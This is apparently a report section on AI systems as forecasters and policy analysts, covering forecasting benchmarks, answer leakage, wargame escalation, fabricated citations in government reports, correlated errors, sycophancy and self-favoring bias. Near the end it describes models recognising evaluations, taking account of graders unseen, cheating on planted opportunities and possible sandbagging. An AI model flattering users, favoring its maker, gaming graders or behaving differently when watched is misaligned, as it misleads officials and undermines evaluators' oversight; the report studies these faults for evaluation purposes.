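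The trial is a kind of independent validation that AI benchmarks rarely get. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund it, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and the funders had no authority over the design. The results showed that written tests had overstated how much mid-2025 models could help beginners with laboratory work. They give little reassurance about the models of late 2026, users with more training, or the worst case that a company's safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's decision was a precaution under uncertainty, and a result with an upper limit of 2.6 doesn't prove it was unnecessary.

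Before the trial, biology experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how easily beginners would learn the work and how much AI would help them. In the 2022 tournament, the same kinds of forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores.

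## AI systems as strategic analysts and how accurate they have been

People made most of the forecasts in the last section, but an official can now put the same kind of question to an AI system, which will search the web, write an analysis and give a probability within minutes. On questions that are settled within a few months, the best of these systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence about their accuracy on the questions that matter most in AI policy, such as whether a proposed law would make a disaster less likely.

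### What the tools do and which ones exist

AI systems can make forecasts, write scenarios, turn a written argument into a probability model, role-play the parties in a crisis, and draft reports for ministers. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes three tools for this work.

With the first, a user might ask "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That is too vague to score, so the system replaces it with several precise questions. It estimates a probability for each, starting from how often similar things have happened, and explains how the precise questions differ from what the user meant. The explanation matters because an accurate forecast of, say, how many British models will appear in a ranking may not answer the original question.

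The scenario tool starts from a situation and a proposed action. Language models make the decisions for each government or company, and a "game master" model determines what happens next. The tool runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred. Forethought warns that a bias in the game master would affect everything that follows, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A user who treats the tool's percentages as real probabilities is in what Thompson and Smith call model-land.

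The third tool would automate open-source intelligence, which means using public records to work out what an organization is doing and why. A reader could click on a news story and see the likely motives of the people in it. AI can easily suggest plausible motives, but there is sometimes not enough public information to tell which one is right.

Of Forethought's three designs, only the forecasting tool is sold commercially. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen all sell AI forecasts, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while an AI forecast can cost less than two dollars. The other two designs are proposals, although researchers have run simpler crisis simulations.

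### From a written argument to a probability

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a prototype that turns texts about AI risk into Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims in which each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of the claims it depends on.

Meyer tried AMTAIR on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

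| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe versions seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
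| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

In AMTAIR's first stage, a language model turns the text into an outline that shows which claims support which. In the second stage it adds the probabilities. For this argument the network then only has to multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

A user can change one number and see how the risk changes. If a policy would cut the probability of the third step from 40% to 20%, the risk falls to about 2.6%. But the network contains no evidence that any policy would do that, so the user has to estimate the policy's effect, which is the most important number.

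Carlsmith's argument is unusually easy to convert because he stated every probability. A claim that depends on three other true-or-false claims needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and few writers give even one. The language model has to estimate the rest, and its estimates can look just like the author's own figures.

Meyer says that AMTAIR cuts weeks of work to minutes, but its extraction is imperfect and its validation "preliminary". Checking that a network matches its source text is closer to verification than to validation. Carlsmith later raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, but a perfect extraction of the original text would still give 5%.

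### Live tests against skilled forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks about events that have not happened yet. Software writes about half of the questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The benchmark adjusts each forecaster's average Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

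index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50.

In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For Google's system the figure was 14%, which is a weaker basis for calling it a tie.

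The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison relies on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually get a top score by luck. The leaderboard had 588 entries by early December.

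The market questions have another weakness, because forecasters can see the market's price. *The copier line*, a reanalysis of ForecastBench's data from August 2026, found that no forecaster had demonstrably beaten the price it was shown. It also notes that superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, which count as much toward their overall score as their 521 data questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as AI bots at the same time. The organizers pick the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't help a bot into the team. They then compare the two teams' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

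100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 66%, the bots get −9.5. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
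| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.3 means a difference of less than 1%. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.9 to 2.4 for spring, which excludes a large lead for either side. This is stronger evidence of a tie than ForecastBench provides. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half.

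The team result overstates how well a typical bot did. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots in the summer contest, their score fell to −12.1, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best people.

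Specialized systems win most of these contests. Alexander estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind them, so an official who asks an ordinary chatbot should expect a somewhat worse forecast.

### Pastcasting and leaked answers

Live tests are slow, so developers also use pastcasting, a kind of hindcast in which the forecaster can't see anything published after a chosen date. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) describe one such test, Bench to the Future 2, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. It has 1,417 questions from October 2025, all resolved by the end of that year. For each question, FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages before the outcome was known, and AI agents search these pages instead of the live web.

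The best of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131, and the weakest, Grok 4.20, had 0.165. The published breakdown of the scores implies that about 27% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 27% every time would have scored about 0.20. Opus's score was roughly a third lower than that. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several forecasts and corrects for known biases, scored 0.119. No people took the test, so it does not show how these scores compare with a skilled human forecaster's.

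Much of Opus's lead came from finding better information. When Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same research notes and turned off search, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.141 and Opus scored 0.153 (lower is better).

A pastcasting score is only meaningful if the model's training data doesn't reveal what happened. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained on data up to January 2026, and when Liptay and colleagues tried it on the October questions, it seemed to use information that wasn't available in October. Telling a model to ignore such information doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment in which models given that instruction still scored very differently from models that didn't have the information.

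Even a small leak of answers can change a ranking. If an agent with a true score of 0.130 already had the answers to one question in twelve, its score would improve to about 0.119, a gain as large as FutureSearch's entire lead over Opus. Answers can also leak through search results, for example when a website updates an old article without changing its date. In 2024 one team announced that its system had slightly beaten the human crowd on 177 past questions. The result did not hold up on other questions, and leaked articles are a plausible reason, according to the review.

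Using saved pages removes most of the danger that the agent will learn what happened later, but perhaps not all. FutureSearch's tool runs a live web search, then discards every page it had not already saved. That search may rank an old page highly because of later events, which could give the agent a hint about the outcome.

The company's newer test, Bench to the Future 3, has 2,386 questions from April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, but its training data ran to May 2026, so it may have seen some of the answers. To check, FutureSearch asked it about five hard-to-guess events from that month, such as who won the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. Its lead was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended, where leaked knowledge should have helped most. These are sensible checks, though FutureSearch ran them itself and ranks its own system first. FutureSearch's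 bot also came second of 284 in a live Metaculus tournament, which leakage can't explain.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that on about a quarter of its 287 questions, AI agents did worse on average than someone who always answers 50%. This result is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever said 25% or 75% would do worse than 50% a quarter of the time, when the less likely outcome happened.

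### Mistaking a threat for a plan

Liptay and colleagues also asked expert human forecasters to read 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. The experts thought most were reasonable but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Typically, the model had misjudged what a leader wanted or whether the leader would do what they had said.

In October 2025 a Nigerian university lecturers' union was on a two-week warning strike. Opus put the chance of a new national strike by the end of the year at 72%, relying on the union president's threat that the next one would be total. The president had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide. Opus read this but left it out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, based on progress in talks on five of seven demands and the union's usual practice of giving the government a few weeks' grace. The union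 suspended the strike and signed an agreement in December.

Opus also gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill. It made 17 searches about the bill but none about the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

AI risk analysts have to make similar judgments about whether a company will keep a safety promise or a government will carry out a threat to regulate. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and nobody has published the same review of its successors.

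### Questions the benchmarks leave out

Very few of the scored questions resemble the ones that people governing AI need to answer, such as whether AI will cause serious harm. Liptay and colleagues list regulation, markets, court cases and wars among the main topics of Bench to the Future 2, but not AI. Metaculus's spring tournament counted AI as one of 17 topics, but its published examples are about whether OpenAI would file to sell shares and whether the US government would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

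No question in Bench to the Future 2 or the spring tournament ran for as long as a year. ForecastBench includes some longer questions, but a system can join its main leaderboard 50 days after entering. A system that first entered in 2026 can't yet have a score on any question that takes more than a year to resolve.

Bench to the Future 2 has no questions that depend on a policy being adopted, and Liptay and colleagues leave those for a later version. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions and expected a better measurement within months.

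Even an accurate answer to such a question could mislead a government. Suppose half of all years are dangerous, and a legislature passes an AI safety law in 80% of dangerous years but only 20% of calm ones. In this example the law always helps:

| | Chance of a serious accident with the law | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 30% | 40% |
| Calm year | 5% | 10% |

In this example, a law lowers the chance of an accident from 40% to 30% when danger is high and from 10% to 5% when it is low. Legislatures tend to act when the danger is already high, so the chance that danger is high is 80% if the law passes and 20% if it doesn't. The correct forecast of an accident is therefore 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% if the law passes, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% if it doesn't. Comparing the two forecasts makes the law look harmful, even though it reduces the risk at both levels of danger.

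AI systems could deal with this by making separate forecasts for dangerous and calm years, and for many other combinations of conditions. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but not of any study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which a government can't do with a law.

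AI systems also seem to underestimate AI progress, as people do. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI has since solved one.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These experiments measure how a model tends to behave, but they can't measure its accuracy because there is no correct outcome to compare its decisions with.

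*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, tested several models on 400 scenarios written by international relations scholars. Variations on these scenarios produced more than 60,000 questions and answers. Some models were much more likely than others to recommend escalating a crisis. All of them recommended escalation more often when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising Russia or China. An official who asked for advice on both sides of the same crisis could therefore get an unbalanced picture. The study is from around early 2025, and most people no longer use the models it tested.

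Longer simulations let the models react to each other. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Two years later, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the simulated crises, according to *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026). Payne warns in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that a model that seems restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another.

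In RAND's *AI as Strategist*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini responded to one another's moves in various scenarios and then discussed the lessons. The author concludes that strategy could become a continuous exchange of moves too fast for people to follow. The experiments are weak evidence for this, and the author calls them "admittedly anecdotal".

The escalation in these results could come from a tendency in the models, from the scenario or from the rules. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown. Researchers could learn more by changing the model, the scenario and the rules one at a time. They could also compare models with people, as *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does for six models in four exercises designed to train people. However, a model that copies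 people's choices would also copy their mistakes.

Real crises are a better test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the Middle East conflict of early 2026 as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at each point. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties and unclear aims. This fits the errors the human experts found in Opus's forecasts.

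Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run by language models should influence policy unless its builders can make an auditable case that it is safe. One danger Matlin lists is "decision laundering", which recalls Saltelli and colleagues' complaint about politicians who use models to justify their plans.

### Officials' chatbots and errors in published reports

Governments already use language models widely for office work. CSIS lists StateChat at the US State Department and NIPRGPT and CamoGPT at the Defense Department, and describes such tools as capable assistants for summarizing data and writing text. Militaries are also experimenting with AI in wargames. The US Marine Corps held a tournament between people and AI, according to Wargaming Weekly (2026), in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*

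Much less is publicly known about whether officials ask these tools for strategic advice. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots for a second opinion. The same year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Neither case shows that a chatbot's answer changed a decision.

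The clearest evidence of harm comes from published reports. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review, costing about A$440,000, by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

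The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. Either the errors were superficial or the recommendations had never depended on the evidence cited for them. Rudge suspected the second, because the corrected version often replaced one false reference with several real ones.

Similar errors have appeared elsewhere. In May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that it cited at least seven studies that do not exist. Some of the report's references contained a tag that OpenAI's software produces. The White House blamed formatting problems. In November 2025 a Canadian news site, *The Independent*, found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by its recommendations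 and said it had used AI for a small number of citations.

Readers found these errors by looking up the references, so these cases are weak evidence of how often AI errors get into government reports. Deloitte and the governments could have made the same check before publication. Checking references would not have caught Opus's mistake about the Brazilian bill, which the model made because it never looked up a summit.

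## How AI analysis of AI risk could mislead the people governing AI

The best AI systems now match skilled forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but a good score on a forecasting benchmark doesn't rule out the errors that can arise when people use these systems to help govern AI. Benchmark questions are neutrally worded, the system's developer rarely has a stake in the outcome, and nobody acts on the answers. People who govern AI are likely to use the systems differently. A minister's adviser might ask four chatbots about a proposed safety law and feel reassured when they agree, even though the question may reveal what the minister hopes to hear and the law may bind the companies that built the chatbots.

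### Several opinions with the same mistake

A second opinion is useful because two advisers probably won't make the same mistake. If they often do, an average of their estimates is less certain than it looks, as with the linked regional economies in the Potsdam damage estimate. When n advisers are equally accurate and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

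independent ones.

| Advisers asked | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.4 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The total can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a million advisers are worth no more than 2.5.

An error correlation of 0.4 is realistic for AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent voters of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. On two other sets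 of questions, the best single model beat the models' majority vote.

Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, since a third of the sentence pairs were the ones people disagreed about most. But human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Asking more models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were still worth about two votes on tasks of this kind. Replacing some of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved the panel. Better models may make the problem worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors.

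*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three forecasts would be only as informative as 1.2 independent ones. That estimate is too pessimistic, because errors can correlate even when forecasters work independently. If two forecasters both stay close to 50%, both will be about 50 points too low whenever the event happens and about 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared fault.

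People share errors too. Most of the British experts surveyed in April 2020 expected far too few deaths. A panel can still be useful when its members share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a test on product data, found that 21 model configurations carried only about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, but did better together than any one alone. The danger is in treating their agreement as confirmation, since models may have learned the same mistakes about AI risk from the same writers. Spiro found that models' errors across five topics resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. Five topics are too few to prove much, but AI models have also underestimated AI progress, as people did.

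### Answers that move toward the user

Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured it in probability estimates. They asked nine AI models seven forecasting questions, one of which was whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, would exist by 2035. Each question came in a bare version, a version from a user in the field who expected the event, and a version from one who doubted it. If a model's average answer is B to the bare question and A to the doubter, its shift toward the doubter is

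(B − A) / B

The shift is the share of the available distance that the estimate moved. For a believer, it is (F − B) / (100 − B), where B is the starting estimate and F is the average answer for a believer. Phan and colleagues combined these results with a similar test about investing in AI companies. Eight of the nine models scored between 9 and 20 out of 100, and the other scored 35.

Two Claude models and Gemini moved 1% to 7% of the way toward believers' views but 22% to 34% of the way toward doubters' views. A model that gave a neutral user an estimate of 50% would give a believer at most 54% and a doubter between 33% and 39%. On questions about AI danger, the same pattern would reassure a skeptical minister more than it would alarm a worried one. Some movement is reasonable, because the users said they worked in the field and an expert's opinion is evidence, but that doesn't explain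 why doubters moved the models so much further.

Average scores can understate how often a model gives in to users on hard questions. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about moral dilemmas with and without a line in which the user disagreed. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the increase in changed verdicts was about 40 percentage points larger on dilemmas where the model's own answers were split than on those where it always answered the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25 points more often overall, but 92 points more often on the ten dilemmas it was least sure about. Claude Opus 5 did not give in at all. Many questions about AI risk are also ones on which a model's answers could easily go either way, although the study tested moral dilemmas rather than forecasts. These measurements depend on wording, and *Are You Sure You're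 Sure?* (2026) warns that researchers usually score sycophancy with an automated grader that nobody has checked against human opinion.

A sycophantic adviser can still improve decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people an average of 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

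Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. It did less to move people away from their leanings, but it did not make them more extreme than people who had no chatbot. This is good evidence against the simplest fear, that flattery entrenches people's opinions. The evidence applies less well to an official who already has a policy to defend and can reword the question until the answer supports that policy.

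### Advice from an interested party

AI companies would gain or lose from many of the laws their systems now give advice on. The rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers paid them. A model could pick up a favorable view of its developer from training, even if the developer never told it to take the company's side.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, registered their plan in advance and asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favorable each answer was. Partiality would be 1 if a model always defended its own maker and always condemned the others:

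| Developer | Partiality toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

For one prompt, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model had to judge whether an article about OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. It answered no, because the claim was unproven and came from a competitor, and added that OpenAI was itself facing lawsuits over copyrighted data. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example. Each point is defensible, and a reader who saw only this answer could not tell whether the model would have been as lenient with another company.

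In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, changing only the name of the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

Another of their tests used a request closer to one a policy researcher might make. A user with a job offer asked for a list of studies on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summary of the paper was also more favorable to the move in the first case. A reader who checked the references would have found a real paper and a plausible summary. Fable mentioned a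 possible conflict of interest in about half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models mentioned one in less than 1% of theirs.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favored their own company and its chief executive, but the preference between companies reversed when researchers told a model that a rival had made it. This suggests the bias depends partly on how a model identifies itself, though nobody knows whether the developers intended it.

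The effects are mostly small, and the newest models that Finke and Casper tested were the least biased. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make it look worse than its rivals. Neither team asked a model for a full analysis of a proposed law. It isn't obvious which way a bias would push such an analysis, because a company might gain from weak rules or from strict ones that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

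### Readers who follow wrong advice

These errors do little harm if the reader notices them. Most of the evidence on whether readers notice comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with the correct one. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the effect was much smaller. Pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or 7%, and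 corrected a mistake after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make them switch to wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

Doctors may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes and found none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias depends on the task, the tool's design and whether the user is accountable for the result.

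In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a right or a wrong answer. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned which chatbot to trust, following the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. The most worrying result for AI policy is that, without this feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

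An official who asks whether a law will prevent a disaster in the 2030s gets no feedback either. Answering that question is what Thompson and Smith call a climate-like task. The official will know more about the subject than the participants knew about their questions, which Jones and colleagues chose because people found them hard, but the radiologists were experts too. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, although the human advisers were other participants, not specialists.

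AI text can also persuade people who did not ask for advice. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written messages change views on policy about as much as human-written ones. Officials already receive persuasive text from lobbyists, so this alone is not a new danger, but AI makes such text much cheaper to produce. A short warning that AI can mislead or have hidden instructions gives some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). But distrust can also make people harder to correct when they are wrong. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model's attempts to correct an economic misconception were less persuasive to people who thought the model was politically biased.

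### Models that suspect a test

Validation depends on a system behaving in use as it did in the test. Unlike a credit model, which can't detect whether a regulator is watching, a language model sometimes writes that it may be in an evaluation, and it may then behave differently.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its measured bias can be too low or too high. When Betley and colleagues added a note telling models that a question was part of an evaluation, the models' bias fell on average. A test that models recognize could therefore make them look more honest than they are in use. Finke and Casper found signs that suspicion could also make a model seem more loyal to its maker. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models suspected a test because the news story was more recent than their training data, and one wondered whether it was supposed to reject fabricated documents that made Anthropic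 look bad. Finke and Casper also couldn't rule out that the newest models seemed less partial because they were better at recognizing tests.

Phan and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in tasks such as proving a theorem or designing a protein. Agents that wrote that someone might be testing their honesty cheated no less often than the others. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators, but it is weak evidence that suspicion has no effect, because the agents most likely to suspect a test are those that have already found the opportunity to cheat.

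Evaluators can't assume that a model's output will show when it is treating a task as a possible test. Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, which Betley and colleagues cite, describe models that took account of how a grader would score them, mostly without writing this in their reasoning.

Live forecasting contests are less exposed to this problem. Recognizing the contest doesn't give a model the answers, because nobody knows them yet. The model could still try harder than it would for an ordinary user, or do badly on purpose to hide its abilities. Betley and colleagues tested current models for deliberate underperformance on evaluations of dangerous abilities and did not find it, though they describe those experiments as exploratory.

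### What AI analysis can do that a committee can't

Researchers found most of the biases in this section by asking a model the same question hundreds of times with one detail changed. Phan and colleagues collected 100 answers to each version of each question, and Huang and Zhang replayed about 760,000 conversations. A human adviser could not give 100 fresh opinions on the same law, with a different company named in half of the requests, but a government that suspects an AI analyst of favoring its maker can run this test in an afternoon.

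An official can change an assumption in an AI analysis and see how the conclusions change, whereas a committee that has spent a year on a report will seldom rewrite it because a minister doubts one number. AI systems can also build up a track record quickly. FutureSearch has scored them on thousands of questions, while Recchia and colleagues had only four predictions from each of their pandemic experts.

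Speed may be the best argument for using AI analysis before it has been validated. EPA published its new social cost of carbon six years after the National Academies had recommended the method. If METR's current estimate of the trend holds, AI time horizons will grow 32-fold during an 18-month inquiry. A committee's description of what AI can do would then be out of date before it was printed, and a flawed analysis that arrived in time could be more useful. But Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone with enough computing power will soon be able to build strong tools for working out what is true, and that the harder problem will be knowing which ones to trust.

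### Checks that people have tried

Recording forecasts before the outcome is known has the best record of any check. It showed that the ranges in IHME's pandemic forecasts were too narrow and confirmed that Google's flu model was accurate. It can't yet test a prediction about the 2030s, but an analyst can be asked to add predictions that resolve sooner. AI 2027 included such predictions, and a later self-assessment found that progress in 2025 had been slower than in its scenario. Showing readers that kind of record might also help them decide when to trust a tool, since feedback helped people do this in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

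Using models from rival developers does more to counter a model's bias toward its own maker than to reduce shared mistakes. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. By the formula above, any number of models would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent opinions in the first case and 2.9 in the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the model family did not remove shared errors. But there is no reason to expect a rival's model to share that bias toward the maker. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company for politically sensitive work. They found no sign that the models grading the answers favored their own makers, but those models were not told which company's model had written each answer.

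Hiding names from a model can eliminate a bias. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labeled as coming from different ones. The agents preferred answers with more prestigious labels and, in some tests, those with their own company's label. Asking for a fair assessment eliminated the bias in Claude but not in OpenAI's agent. Telling the agents to read only the questions and answers, and not the column of labels, eliminated it in both. An analyst could likewise hide company names in a policy question, unless the answer depends on which company is involved.

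Publishing the prompts and assumptions would let outsiders repeat these tests. Finke and Casper released their code, as did Betley and colleagues, but consultants such as Deloitte have been slower to make their work public. Readers of a published prompt still can't tell how many others the analyst tried first, which is a reason to register the prompt in advance, as Finke and Casper did. Openness mainly helps people who have time to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that showing doctors the reasons for AI advice does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

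Independent evaluators have begun to test for some of these faults. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes rigorous tests for bias, sycophancy and manipulation, and a tool that would let readers trace any claim to its source. *CheatBench*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, already does some of this testing, including for sycophancy in a forecast about artificial general intelligence. But it measures general tendencies, so a government would still need someone to examine the particular analysis it was about to use. That reviewer would also need the authority that US guidance recommends for people who challenge banks' models. METR has no such authority over AI companies, and it could not show readers the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its assessment.
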